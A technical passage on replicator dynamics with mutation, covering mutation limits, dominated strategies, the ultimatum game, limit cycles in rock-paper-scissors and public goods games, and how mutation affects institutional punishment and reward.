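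These two actions earn the same payoff, so selection doesn't change their ratio and only mutation can determine it. Let f be their common payoff, and let c_2 and c_3 be their target probabilities. At a rest point, x_2(f̄ − f + M) = Mc_2 and x_3(f̄ − f + M) = Mc_3. Dividing the first equation by the second gives x_2/x_3 = c_2/c_3, so the second action's share of the half is c_2/(c_2 + c_3). The ratio is the same at every positive mutation rate and in the limit.

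Because no single point is the limit for all targets, Bauer and colleagues also define mutation limits that are sets. A mutation limit is a closed, connected set of states that contains a limit rest point for every choice of targets and has no smaller subset with the same property. In their example, the whole line of Nash equilibria is a mutation limit. They prove that every game with smooth payoffs has at least one mutation limit.

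The line of cooperators and punishers is not a mutation limit, because for some targets no rest point approaches any part of it. Full defection is a mutation limit by itself, so the existence theorem still holds. Whether a cooperative state survives small mutation in this game therefore depends on how mutation works.

### A dominated strategy can decide the limit

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more in every population state. Game theorists often delete such strategies before looking for equilibria, since no Nash equilibrium contains them. Izquierdo and Izquierdo show that deleting them can give the wrong limit when mutation is present.

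In the example, strategies 1 and 2 earn 1 against themselves and each other. Both players earn α when strategy 1 meets strategy 3, and β when strategy 2 meets strategy 3, where α and β are less than 1. Strategy 3 earns less against itself than the larger of α and β, so strategy 3 is strictly dominated. Every mixture of strategies 1 and 2 is a Nash equilibrium.

The limit under uniform additive mutation follows by the same method as for punishers. Let s be the share of strategy 1 on the line. Strategy 3 earns less than the average by (1 − α)s + (1 − β)(1 − s), so its frequency is

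x_3 ≈ μ/[(1 − α)s + (1 − β)(1 − s)].

Strategy 1 earns (α − β)x_3 more than strategy 2. Selection and mutation balance along the line when

s(1 − s)(α − β)x_3 + μ(1 − 2s) = 0.

Substituting x_3 and multiplying out leaves (1 − β)(1 − s)² = (1 − α)s², and therefore

s/(1 − s) = √[(1 − β)/(1 − α)].

This agrees with the formula Izquierdo and Izquierdo derive for reproductive mutation. Near the line, everyone earns about 1 and reproduces at about the same rate, so the two forms of mutation have the same limit.

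If α = 0.01 and β = 0.99, strategy 1 has a share of about 0.09 in the limit. If we swap the two values, its share is about 0.91. When the total mutation rate is one in ten thousand, only about 0.03% of the population uses strategy 3 in either case. Yet if we deleted strategy 3 first, the remaining two strategies would have identical payoffs, and uniform mutation would divide the population equally between them, whatever α and β are.

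The same error can occur in the public goods game. Defectors are absent from the cooperative limit, but deleting them in advance would give 50% punishers instead of 37%. Deleting punishers because they are weakly dominated would leave full defection as the only limit. One therefore has to find the limit in the full game before removing absent strategies.

The proportions on the line also affect what happens later. Izquierdo and Izquierdo describe a fourth species that does badly against species 1 but well against species 2 and itself. Whether it can invade depends on how common species 2 is, which in turn depends on a third species that is almost never seen.

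Boylan's test requires an equilibrium to survive every permitted form of mutation. Boylan proves that any equilibrium that passes this test still passes after a dominated strategy is deleted. The proof works because the permitted forms include mutation that never produces the dominated strategy. But no equilibrium passes when the limit depends on the details of mutation. This rules out every point on the line in Izquierdo and Izquierdo's example, where different mutation targets lead to different limits. Boylan proves that a surviving equilibrium exists only for games that satisfy a condition that excludes such lines.

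Torstensson (2005), in *Evolutionary Dynamics and a Refinement of the Neutral Stability Criterion*, had hoped that repeated small disturbances would remove weakly dominated strategies. In the test case, strategies 1 and 2 both earn 2 against themselves and each other, but against strategy 3, strategy 1 earns 1 and strategy 2 earns nothing. Strategy 3 earns 0 against the other two. With the same additive term as here, interpreted as migration, a simulation led to 56.3% strategy 1 and 43.7% strategy 2. The balance condition is s² + 3s − 2 = 0, which gives 56.2%. (The small difference may come from stopping the simulation early, since movement along the line takes on the order of a million units of time at the migration rate used.)

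Torstensson explains the result by two opposing flows. Strategy 3 gives strategy 1 an advantage that shrinks as strategy 3 becomes rare, while migration replaces more users of strategy 1 than of strategy 2 once strategy 1 is more common. Torstensson also examines a process in which players switch to better strategies but no strategy can fall below a minimum share. Strategy 2, which is weakly dominated, vanishes in this process as the minimum goes to zero. Keeping strategy 3 present is therefore not enough to preserve strategy 2, which also needs the random flow of players away from strategy 1.

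### Evolutionary drift and the ultimatum game

Economists call this kind of slow movement evolutionary drift. In a finite population, chance also moves the state along the line, but drift as meant here has a definite direction, determined by the mutation term.

Bomze and Bürger (1995), in *Stability by Mutation in Evolutionary Games*, study drift in populations whose members can use any mixture of the pure strategies. Without mutation, such models typically have continuous sets of rest points. Mutation replaces sets of neutrally stable equilibria, where small groups of mutants gain no advantage, with isolated, asymptotically stable points. In the public goods game with three pure strategies, the mixtures with more than 10% punishers are also neutrally stable, but mutation leaves one stable and one unstable point among them, or none if punishing lowers the punisher's payoff too much.

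Binmore and Samuelson (1999), in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*, argue that a model should include drift explicitly whenever equilibria form connected sets, because the stability of such a set can depend on which disturbances it faces. They give a sufficient condition for drift to create strongly stable rest points near such a set. The sets they study arise when equilibria differ only in how players would respond to situations that never occur in equilibrium. Cooperators and punishers differ in this way because they behave identically until somebody defects.

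The best-known application is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither receives anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so the textbook prediction is that proposers offer as little as possible. In experiments, however, responders often refuse low offers.

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, analyse a small version of the Ultimatum Game with separate populations of proposers and responders. A proposer has four units and offers the responder either two, which the responder always accepts, or one. Let y be the fraction of responders who would accept the low offer. A high offer earns the proposer 2, and a low offer earns 3y on average. If all proposers make high offers, responders earn the same whether or not they would accept low ones, so there is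 a line of rest points. Those with y up to 2/3 are Nash equilibria.

Suppose that proposers switch at random at total rate M_1 and responders at total rate M_2, with both options equally likely. Mutation produces low offers at rate M_1/2 and selection removes them at rate 2 − 3y, so their share is about M_1/[2(2 − 3y)]. Each low offer costs a responder who refuses it one unit. Selection therefore raises y at the rate y(1 − y)M_1/[2(2 − 3y)], while mutation pulls it toward one half at the rate M_2(y − 1/2). The two balance when

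M_2/M_1 = y(1 − y)/[(2 − 3y)(2y − 1)].

Between y = 1/2 and y = 2/3, the right-hand side is at least 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8. If responders switch at random less than 5.8 times as often as proposers, the population ends at the textbook prediction. Above this ratio, a second stable outcome appears in which nearly all proposers make high offers. At a ratio of 10, for example, 53% of responders would accept a low offer at the stable rest point on the line, and 64% would at an unstable one. Like punishers, responders who refuse low offers survive because their strategy rarely lowers their payoff.

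Even when the mutation rates are arbitrarily small, the outcome depends on their ratio, not their size. Gale and colleagues find a similar result in simulations where players divide 40 units. With equal rates, the most common offer in the long run is 7, whether the rates are 0.1 or 0.0001. It is 9 if responders' rate is ten times proposers', and 1 if proposers' rate is a hundred times responders'. They argue that responders should be more erratic than proposers, because people take less care when less is at stake, and a responder who refuses a low offer loses little.

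The direction of mutation matters as well as its rate. Gale and colleagues point out that if an accepted low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, low offers would be more profitable even when half the responders refused them. No ratio of mutation rates could then sustain high offers if mutants were equally likely to accept and refuse low ones, but high offers could survive if enough mutants refused. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* extends the analysis to many possible offers and finds that equilibria with lower offers are easier to stabilise, partly because proposers have more to lose by deviating from them.

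Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, conclude that mutation bias is the main reason for the generous offers in the model of Gale and colleagues. When mutants choose uniformly from the whole range, the average new responder demands about half the money, far more than selection favours. The results change substantially when they replace this with local mutation, in which new values lie close to the old ones.

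*Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* (Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok, 2005) also uses local mutation. Its populations quickly approach one of a set of states in which the average offer can be well above zero. They then move toward a single final state over a time inversely proportional to the mutation rate, as on the line of cooperators and punishers. The average offer in the final state appears to fall to zero as the mutation rate goes to zero, but so slowly that it is still well above zero at very small rates.

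Experiments can also test these models, which predict how many responders set each minimum acceptable offer. According to Akdeniz and van Veelen, both the original model of Gale and colleagues and the version with local mutation predict that the lowest minimum is the most common and that higher ones are steadily rarer. Laboratory data do not show this pattern. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that a satisfactory explanation must include some benefit from refusing, such as getting better offers from proposers who know that the responder will turn down a poor one.

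## Testing whether the shifted equilibrium is stable or gives way to cycles

A population may settle at a rest point, circle it forever, or swing away from it. Additive uniform mutation tends to damp these oscillations because it shrinks every displacement from the rest point at the same rate. But mutation also moves the rest point to a state where selection may act differently, so a stability test has to include both effects.

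### How mutation changes the eigenvalues

The mutation term μ(1 − n x_i) has derivative −nμ with respect to x_i and zero with respect to the other frequencies. If J is the Jacobian of the replicator equation at some state, the Jacobian with mutation at that state is J − nμI, where I is the identity matrix. If Ju = λu, then (J − nμI)u = (λ − nμ)u, so at any state mutation subtracts nμ from every eigenvalue.

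Bauer and colleagues use this to describe high mutation rates. If nμ exceeds the largest real part of any eigenvalue of J anywhere on the simplex, there is only one rest point, and it is asymptotically stable. In the earlier game, where cooperating has the higher payoff only when more than 30% cooperate, this largest real part is 0.263, so the population converges to the same mix from every starting point when μ is above 0.132.

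At low mutation rates, the movement of the rest point also matters. The point moves by an amount of order μ, which changes J by the same order as the nμ that mutation subtracts. In the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors, where scissors wins 2 from paper and every other win is worth 1, the eigenvalues at the rest point are purely imaginary without mutation. Subtracting 3μ alone would give a real part of −3μ, but the correct value is −3.5μ because the rest point also moves.

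With three strategies, displacements within the simplex have two eigenvalues. Their sum is the trace of the Jacobian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. The average payoff in this game is always zero, so selection changes x_i at the rate x_i f_i. A strategy earns nothing against itself, so the derivative of this rate with respect to x_i is f_i, and selection contributes f_R + f_P + f_S to the trace. This sum is zero at the old rest point. At the new one, the three payoffs are μ, −μ and −μ to first order, so selection contributes −μ and mutation contributes −6μ, for a total of −7μ. Two complex eigenvalues have equal real parts, so each has real part −7μ/2.

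Shifting a rest point can also make it unstable. Suppose that in the same game each user of strategy i earns an extra 16(x_S − x_P)(x_i − x_i*), where x* is the old rest point. This payoff is too small near x* to affect the first-order shift, but at the new rest point it adds 14μ to the trace, and the real part of the eigenvalues becomes +3.5μ. In asymmetric games, one therefore has to calculate the eigenvalues at the new rest point.

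### Rock-paper-scissors with uniform mutation

Mobilia (2009), in *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations*, studies a symmetric version in which the winner earns 1, the loser earns −ε, and equal strategies earn 0. Let x, y and z be the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors. The payoffs are

- f_R = z − εy,
- f_P = x − εz,
- f_S = y − εx,

and their average is f̄ = (1 − ε)(xy + yz + zx).

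Without mutation, the outcome depends on whether a loss lowers a strategy's payoff by more than a win raises it. If ε < 1, the population spirals in to the even mix. If ε = 1, it follows a closed orbit around the even mix, determined by its starting point. If ε > 1, it spirals outward and stays near each corner in turn, for longer each time. In a finite population, chance would soon eliminate two of the strategies.

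The even mix remains a rest point at every mutation rate, so here subtracting 3μ gives the exact eigenvalues. The average payoff does not change to first order near the even mix. A small displacement u therefore satisfies

du_R/dt = (u_S − εu_P)/3 − 3μu_R,

and the other two equations follow by rotating the strategies. The solutions are oscillations in which the three strategies follow one another a third of a turn apart. Their eigenvalues are

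(ε − 1)/6 − 3μ ± i(1 + ε)/(2√3).

The real part is zero at μ = (ε − 1)/18. Above this threshold the even mix is stable, and below it small oscillations grow. A change in which a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses into positive real parts is called a Hopf bifurcation, and it typically creates a cycle. Mobilia solved the equations for ε = 1.225, where the threshold is 0.0125:

| μ | Real part | Long-run behaviour |
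|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0375 | Each frequency jumps between almost 0 and almost 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0345 | Regular oscillation, still almost from 0 to 1 but much faster |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | Regular oscillation around one third, with a period of about 10 |
| 0.02 | −0.0225 | Damped oscillation that settles at one third |

A cycle must exist at every positive mutation rate below the threshold. Mutation keeps each frequency above a minimum, about 0.08% for μ = 0.001, so the population cannot approach the boundary. The even mix is the only rest point and it repels nearby states, so the population cannot settle there either. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which applies in two dimensions, the population must therefore approach a closed orbit. This orbit is a limit cycle, meaning that the population approaches it from many starting points, unlike the closed orbits at ε = 1 without mutation, which do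 not attract nearby states.

Just below the threshold the cycle is small, and its radius grows with the square root of the eigenvalues' real part. For ε = 1.2, the threshold is μ = 0.0111. In Mobilia's approximation, at μ = 0.01 each strategy's frequency swings about 0.15 to either side of one third. A numerical solution of the full equations gives a similar cycle.

### Ruling out cycles with the divergence test

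Eigenvalues describe only the behavior near a rest point, so a cycle could still exist further away from a stable one. With three strategies, the Bendixson–Dulac test can rule this out. On a closed orbit, the population moves along the orbit and never across it, even if its velocity is multiplied by a positive function B. If the multiplied velocity had negative divergence everywhere, there would have to be a net flow into the region inside the orbit. No closed orbit can then exist, because nothing flows across it.

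For the zero-sum game (ε = 1), take B = 1/(xyz). Since z = 1 − x − y, the product rule gives a divergence of B times

trace − [(dx/dt)/x + (dy/dt)/y + (dz/dt)/z].

The trace is f_R + f_P + f_S − 6μ. The square bracket is f_R + f_P + f_S + μ(1/x + 1/y + 1/z) − 9μ. The payoffs cancel, which leaves

(μ/(xyz)) (3 − 1/x − 1/y − 1/z).

The three reciprocals add up to at least 9, so this is negative throughout the interior for every positive μ. Mutation therefore removes all the closed orbits. Since the even mix is the only rest point, the population converges to it from every starting point.

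For other values of ε, the average payoff is no longer zero, and the divergence gains the term −f̄/(xyz). When ε > 1, −f̄ is at most (ε − 1)/3, so the divergence is at most [(ε − 1)/3 − 6μ]/(xyz). This bound is negative, and therefore no cycles exist, whenever μ exceeds (ε − 1)/18, the same threshold found from the eigenvalues.

The divergence test does not extend to more strategies, but zero-sum games have another property that does. Let x̂ be a rest point with mutation in a symmetric zero-sum game with n strategies, and measure the distance from it by V = Σ x̂_i ln(x̂_i/x_i), which is zero only at x̂. Since f̄ = 0,

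dV/dt = −Σ x̂_i (f_i(x) + μ/x_i − nμ).

What x̂ earns against x is the negative of what x earns against x̂, so −Σ x̂_i f_i(x) = Σ x_i f_i(x̂). The rest point equation gives f_i(x̂) = nμ − μ/x̂_i. Substituting both and collecting terms yields

dV/dt = −μ Σ (x_i − x̂_i)²/(x_i x̂_i).

The distance therefore shrinks until the population reaches x̂, so x̂ must be the only rest point. This holds for any number of strategies and any positive mutation rate μ, although convergence is slow when μ is small.

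### Other patterns of mutation

Toupo and Strogatz ask whether the cycles require every strategy to mutate into every other. They consider patterns in which only some changes are possible, all at rate μ. If the pattern leaves the even mix a rest point, the threshold with k possible changes is

μ = (ε − 1)/(3k).

In their notation, ε stands for what is written here as ε − 1. The formula follows from the trace. Each possible change, say from rock to paper, removes users of rock at rate μx and so contributes −μ to the trace. Selection contributes (ε − 1)/3, so with k possible changes the two effects balance when kμ = (ε − 1)/3. The patterns that leave the even mix in place have two, three, four or six possible changes, and in each of them the cycle appears when the fraction of the population that mutates per unit of time falls below (ε − 1)/9, or 2.5% for ε = 1.225.

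When only one mutation is possible, the rest point moves away from the even mix. The threshold mutation rate is then slightly below (ε − 1)/3, and it is the same whether rock mutates into paper or paper into rock. The rest points differ in the two cases, and Toupo and Strogatz found no explanation for why the thresholds match. The trace of the Jacobian at the rest point explains most of the match. At a small distance ρ from the even mix, selection contributes (ε − 1)(1/3 − 2ρ²) to the trace. To first order, reversing the mutation moves the rest point equally far in the opposite direction, so ρ² is the same. This reproduces their threshold up to and including the term −4(ε − 1)³/27.

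When ε > 1, the point where all three strategies coexist is unstable even without mutation. A small mutation rate replaces the widening swings with a stable cycle, and a larger one makes the point stable. This differs from the statement in their abstract that arbitrarily small mutation rates can destabilise coexistence.

The question arose from their earlier work with David Rand on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with tit-for-tat players. They found stable cycles of cooperation and defection in all seven mutation patterns they tried, six that allow only one kind of mutation and one that allows every kind. The cycles occur even when the mutation rate and the cost of playing tit-for-tat are both arbitrarily close to zero. No one has proved, for either game, that this holds for every mutation pattern. In *Hopf Bifurcations and Limit Cycles in Evolutionary Network Dynamics*, Pais, Caicedo-Núñez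 and Leonard (2012) prove conditions under which Hopf bifurcations and stable limit cycles occur in a replicator equation with mutation and three or more strategies.

### The optional public goods game

Public goods games can also have a cyclic structure. In the optional version, loners stay out of the game and receive a fixed income σ, which is positive but less than the r − 1 that each member of a fully cooperative group earns when c = 1. Anyone who finds no partner also receives σ. Defectors do well among cooperators, and loners do well among defectors. When most people are loners, the few who take part play in small groups, where contributors get back a large share of their own contribution, so cooperators do well again.

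Hauert (2003), in *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, reports that an interior rest point exists when r > 2 and that closed orbits surround it. The same point is stable under a different rule for changing strategy, in which everyone who revises switches to the best reply to the current population.

Mutation turns the closed orbits into inward spirals. Let z be the frequency of loners and φ the share of cooperators among those who take part. A participant finds no partner with probability z^(d−1), and otherwise participants earn (r − 1)φ on average. The equations are therefore

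dφ/dt = −φ(1 − φ)A(z) + μ(1 − 2φ)/(1 − z),

dz/dt = h(z)[σ − (r − 1)φ] + μ(1 − 3z),

where h(z) = z(1 − z)(1 − z^(d−1)). A(z) is the amount by which defectors out-earn cooperators, which depends only on how many people take part.

We apply the divergence test with the multiplier 1/[φ(1 − φ)h(z)]. The selection part of the first equation becomes −A(z)/h(z), which does not depend on φ, and the selection part of the second no longer depends on z, so selection contributes nothing to the divergence. Mutation contributes a positive multiple of the derivative of 1/φ − 1/(1 − φ) with respect to φ, and a positive multiple of the derivative of (1 − 3z)/h(z) with respect to z. Both functions are decreasing, so the divergence is negative. The game therefore has no cycles under additive uniform mutation, whatever the values of μ, d, r and σ.

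For d = 5, r = 3 and σ = 1, the rest point without mutation has 26.9% cooperators, 26.9% defectors and 46.1% loners. At μ = 0.01, the shares are 26.6%, 27.4% and 46.0%, and this is the only rest point. The eigenvalues there have a real part of about −3.4μ, so at μ = 0.01 the oscillations around the rest point halve in size roughly every 20 units of time, slightly longer than one cycle. At μ = 0.001, they take about 11 cycles to halve. In finite populations, random fluctuations counteract this damping.

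### Excluding defectors from the group

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions*, study a public goods game that the same group plays for several rounds. Excluders contribute, pay 0.1 to monitor the group, and from a certain round on expel every defector at a cost of 0.4 each. If expulsion comes early enough, defectors replace cooperators, excluders replace defectors, and cooperators replace excluders because cooperators don't pay for monitoring.

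The paper describes the resulting oscillations as a limit cycle even without mutation. It also proves that the interior rest point is unstable and that the cycle along the boundary attracts nearby states. The divergence test shows that no closed orbit lies between them. Take groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1, an average of five rounds, and expulsion in the second round. With frequencies x, y and z of cooperators, defectors and excluders, the payoff formulas in the paper give

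- a = f_C − f_D = 7.6 − 9.6(1 − z)⁴,
- b = f_C − f_E = 0.1 + 1.6y − 9.6(1 − z)³y.

Multiplying the flow by 1/(xyz) gives it a divergence of 1/(xyz) times yz(∂a/∂z + ∂b/∂y) − z(1 − z)∂b/∂z. The terms with 9.6 cancel, which leaves 1.6yz, so the divergence is 1.6/x. This is positive everywhere, so the flow has no closed orbits and the population must spiral outward to the boundary.

Small oscillations around the rest point grow very slowly. The rest point has 92.8% cooperators, 1.5% defectors and 5.7% excluders, and the real part of its eigenvalues is only 0.0007. A small oscillation takes nearly 1,000 units of time, or about 65 turns around the rest point, to double in size, so a plot over a shorter period can easily look like a closed cycle.

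This game also shows how misleading it can be to ignore the movement of the rest point. Under additive mutation, the trace at the new rest point is

1.6yz − μ(1/x + 1/y + 1/z − 3).

The reciprocals are large because defectors and excluders are rare. At the frequencies given above, the bracket is about 80, and the rest point becomes stable at μ ≈ 0.000018. If we instead subtracted 3μ from the old eigenvalues, the 80 would become 6 and the threshold would be 0.00023, about 13 times too high.

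Liu and colleagues use reproductive mutation, with the same error probability q for each wrong strategy. Near the rest point everyone earns about 9.8, so q has roughly the same effect as an additive rate of 9.8q, and the threshold is close to q = 2 × 10⁻⁶. This threshold agrees with their numerical solutions, which oscillate around an unstable point at q = 10⁻⁸ and converge to a stable mix at q = 10⁻⁴. As q increases further, up to 0.1, the stable point moves toward the even mix.

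### Games in which cycles are impossible

Hofbauer's result for games in which both players always receive the same payoff, and mutation rates depend only on the target, rests on a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction along every solution. For uniform mutation one can take

V = f̄/2 + μ Σ ln x_i.

If the payoffs are symmetric, the derivative of f̄/2 with respect to x_i is f_i. The derivative of V is therefore f_i + μ/x_i, which is the adjusted payoff g_i from the bonus form of the equation. Since dx_i/dt = x_i(g_i − ḡ),

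dV/dt = Σ g_i x_i (g_i − ḡ) = Σ x_i (g_i − ḡ)².

This is the variance of the adjusted payoffs in the population. It is positive except at rest points, where all adjusted payoffs are equal. The population therefore cannot cycle, because a cycle would return V to an earlier value, and V always increases away from rest points. Without mutation, the same calculation gives Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, by which average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. With mutation, average payoff can fall even while V increases.

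A similar function works for the linear public goods game with any number of contribution levels, even though its payoffs are not symmetric. Everyone receives the same expected benefit from the contributions of others, and this benefit cancels in f_i − f̄. Only a fixed net cost for each level remains, so strategy i has a constant payoff b_i. Replacing f̄/2 by Σ b_i x_i in V again gives a quantity that always increases. Cycles in public goods games therefore require payoff differences that depend on the state of the population, which can arise from an option to stay out or to exclude defectors.

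### Two populations: matching pennies and coordination

When two populations play against each other, the test is especially simple. Suppose each has two actions, and let x and y be the shares that use the first action. If g_X(y) and g_Y(x) are the payoff advantages of this action, the equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)g_X(y) + M(1/2 − x),

dy/dt = y(1 − y)g_Y(x) + M(1/2 − y).

Without mutation, both advantages are zero at an interior rest point, and neither population's advantage depends on its own composition. The diagonal entries of the Jacobian are therefore zero, so its two eigenvalues sum to zero. If the rest point is regular, the eigenvalues are either ±iω, which gives rotation, or a positive and a negative number of equal size.

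Matching pennies is of the first kind. The row player wins 1 if their actions match, and the column player wins 1 if they differ. Then g_X = 2y − 1 and g_Y = 1 − 2x, and the eigenvalues at the even mix are ±0.5i. Mutation changes them to −M ± 0.5i, so the populations spiral in to the even mix at any positive mutation rate. In a coordination game where both players earn 1 if they match, g_Y = 2x − 1 and the eigenvalues are ±0.5. Mutation changes the larger one to 0.5 − M, which is positive when M is below 0.5. So at low mutation rates, the populations leave the even mix and end up near one of the two ways of coordinating.

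With unequal payoffs or mutation targets, the rest point moves, but Bauer (2020), in *Mutation in Evolutionary Game Dynamics and Learning*, shows that the conclusion still holds. If a mutant in the row population uses the first action with probability c, the first diagonal entry at the new rest point is

−M[(x − c)² + c(1 − c)]/[x(1 − x)].

This is always negative, and so is the second entry, which has the same form. A regular interior equilibrium therefore becomes stable under weak mutation exactly when the determinant of its original Jacobian is positive, as in matching pennies. If the determinant is negative, as in the coordination game, the equilibrium remains unstable.

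Bauer also proves that mutation stabilises every rest point in two-population zero-sum games with any number of actions. Rock-paper-scissors in a single population is a special case, because two identical populations that start alike remain alike. But populations can take a very long time to approach the rest point. In matching pennies, one cycle takes about 12.6 units of time, while at M = 0.000625, the highest rate in Bauer's numerical example, a deviation takes about 1,100 units to halve. Bauer and colleagues warn that slowly settling populations, such as hosts and parasites, may therefore appear to cycle permanently in field data collected over a short period.

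In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) use the same effect to make learning algorithms converge. Each player chooses actions at random, with a probability for each action. After each round, the algorithm raises the probability of the chosen action in proportion to the payoff it earned, then moves all the probabilities slightly toward a fixed mix. With small enough steps, the probabilities closely follow the replicator equation with additive mutation over any fixed period. The paper proves that in zero-sum games the players keep returning to any chosen neighbourhood of the equilibrium if the mutation rate and step size are small enough. In tests on versions of rock-paper-scissors with three, five and nine actions, the algorithm approached the equilibrium every time. Three other, more complicated algorithms did so with three actions but failed with nine at the settings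 tested. All four algorithms failed in a three-player version of matching pennies, where the first player tries to match the second, the second to match the third, and the third to differ from the first. If a win pays 1 and a loss 0, the eigenvalues at this game's equilibrium without mutation are −0.5 and 0.25 ± 0.43i, so the equilibrium is unstable unless M exceeds 0.25.

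## Following the equilibria as the mutation rate grows: institutional punishment and reward

The first-order formula describes how a rest point moves when μ is small, but not what happens when two rest points meet. In a game with two strategies, one can follow every rest point through all mutation rates. Doing so for a public goods game where an institution fines defectors shows that a small increase in the mutation rate can abruptly end widespread cooperation.

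### Solving for the mutation rate

Let x be the frequency of cooperators and g(x) = f_C − f_D their payoff advantage. A rest point satisfies

x(1 − x)g(x) + μ(1 − 2x) = 0.

Solving this for x may mean finding the roots of a high-degree polynomial, but the equation is linear in μ. It is therefore easier to choose x and ask which mutation rate would make it a rest point:

μ = m(x), where m(x) = x(1 − x)g(x)/(2x − 1).

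If we plot m(x) against x and draw a horizontal line at height μ, the rest points are where the line meets the curve. No rest point can lie where m(x) is negative.

The curve also determines stability, because away from x = 1/2 the dynamics are

dx/dt = (2x − 1)(m(x) − μ).

When cooperators are in the majority, a rest point is stable if the curve is falling there and unstable if it is rising. The reverse holds when they are in the minority. Raising μ from any value therefore moves every stable rest point toward the even mix and every unstable one away from it. At a peak of the curve, a stable and an unstable rest point meet in a fold bifurcation, and neither exists for higher μ.

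At the even mix, x = 1/2, mutation has no net effect, so dx/dt = g(1/2)/4 for every μ. Unless g(1/2) is zero, no rest point can cross x = 1/2 as μ grows.

### A budget for fines and rewards

In the incentive model of Balabanova and colleagues, each group of d players has a budget of dδ, or δ per player. The group's cooperators divide a share ω of this equally, and the rest pays for equal fines on its defectors, who lose b for each unit spent. *First carrot, then stick* analyses this kind of budget without mutation.

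The institution can spend its money on fines only if the group contains a defector, which has probability 1 − x^d. A group contains d(1 − x) defectors on average, so the average fine per defector is b(1 − ω)δ(1 − x^d)/(1 − x). The same reasoning gives the average reward, and the payoff gap becomes

g(x) = −c(1 − r/d) + ωδ[1 − (1 − x)^d]/x + b(1 − ω)δ(1 − x^d)/(1 − x).

A fixed budget affects each person more when fewer people share it. If the whole budget goes to fines and b = 1, a lone defector in a group pays dδ, but each member of a group with only defectors pays δ. A lone cooperator likewise gets the largest reward. Punishment is therefore better at protecting cooperation that already exists, and reward is better at helping cooperators when they are rare.

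### Punishment that fails suddenly

Take the five-player game with r = 3 and c = 1, and let the institution spend δ = 0.2 entirely on fines, with b = 1. The payoff gap is then

g(x) = 0.2(x + x² + x³ + x⁴ − 1),

which rises from −0.2 at full defection to 0.6 at full cooperation. Without mutation, both corners are stable, and an unstable rest point at 51.9% cooperators separates them. Additive mutation changes the share of cooperators at the three rest points as follows:

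| μ | Stable, mostly defectors | Unstable | Stable, mostly cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 51.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 5.0% | 52.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.05 | 25.0% | 54.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.08 | 38.6% | 65.4% | 73.4% |
| 0.09 | 41.8% | none | none |

The curve m(x) peaks at a mutation rate of 0.081 when x = 0.69, where the cooperative state meets the unstable one. Just below this rate, a population can remain at about 69% cooperators, but just above it, every population ends up with about 39%.

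Cooperation declines gradually over the first four rows, as would be expected if mutation only blurred the outcome. Raising μ from 0.080 to 0.082 then nearly halves the share of cooperators, a drop that the earlier pattern does not suggest. Reducing the mutation rate again does not undo the collapse, because the population then follows the other stable state, where the share of cooperators falls as μ falls. If μ returns to 0.01, the population settles at 5% cooperators, although 98% would also be stable.

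The collapse can also be slow enough to miss. At μ = 0.082, if the population starts with only cooperators, their share takes about 320 time units to fall to 50%, and it spends more than half of that time between 74% and 66%. A simulation that stopped after 100 units would show about 70% cooperators and little sign of change. At μ = 0.09, the fall to 50% takes only about 86 units.

### How mutation changes the budget an institution needs

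The rest-point equation is linear in δ as well, so one can hold μ fixed and solve for the budget. For punishment in the worked game, this gives

δ = [0.4x(1 − x) − μ(1 − 2x)]/(x − x⁶).

The turning points of this curve are the budgets at which one of the stable states appears or disappears:

| μ | Smallest budget that sustains the cooperative state | Budget at which the defecting state disappears |
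|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.400 |
| 0.01 | 0.119 | 0.294 |
| 0.05 | 0.174 | 0.218 |

A mutation rate of 0.01 raises the budget needed to sustain cooperation by about half and lowers the budget needed to escape defection by about a quarter. Mutation replaces some members of any majority, so it weakens whichever state the population is in. Above μ ≈ 0.096, the dynamics have only one rest point, whatever the budget.

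With a budget of 0.25, mutation therefore has the opposite effect. The defecting state meets the unstable one at μ = 0.025 and disappears. At μ = 0.03, the population reaches 96% cooperators from any starting point. The sign of g(1/2) determines which of the two stable states persists at high mutation rates, and this sign changes at δ = 0.206.

### How many rest points there can be

Write a = c(1 − r/d) for the advantage of defecting without incentives. With additive mutation only, the growth of cooperators is

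G(x) = −ax(1 − x) + ωδ[(1 − x) − (1 − x)^(d+1)] + b(1 − ω)δ[x − x^(d+1)] + μ(1 − 2x).

Differentiating three times removes everything except the two highest powers:

G‴(x) = (d + 1)d(d − 1)δ[ω(1 − x)^(d−2) − b(1 − ω)x^(d−2)].

If groups have at least three members and the institution uses both fines and rewards, the bracket falls steadily from a positive to a negative value, so G‴ has one zero. A function's derivative has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so G″ has at most two zeros, G′ at most three and G at most four. If the institution uses only fines or only rewards, G‴ has no zero between the corners, and G has at most three zeros.

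For positive μ, additive mutation makes G positive at full defection and negative at full cooperation. The number of rest points is therefore odd, either one or three, except when two of them coincide. When there are three, they are stable, unstable and stable in order of increasing cooperation, as in the worked example. Balabanova and colleagues prove that there can be zero to four rest points, but their result also covers copying errors, which can produce an even number when negative payoffs push the flow out of the simplex.

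### Punishment or reward

When the budget is large, punishment leaves fewer defectors than reward does. Near full cooperation, the share of defectors is about μ/g(1), where g(1) is dδ − a under punishment with b = 1 and δ − a under reward. In the five-player game with δ = 1 and μ = 0.01, this gives 0.2% defectors under punishment and 1.7% under reward. As the budget grows, the ratio of the share under reward to the share under punishment approaches the group size d.

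For intermediate budgets, the comparison between punishment and reward depends on the mutation rate. If the institution spends δ = 0.2 on rewards, the only stable state has 48.1% cooperators at μ = 0. Mutation hardly moves this state because it is already close to the even mix.

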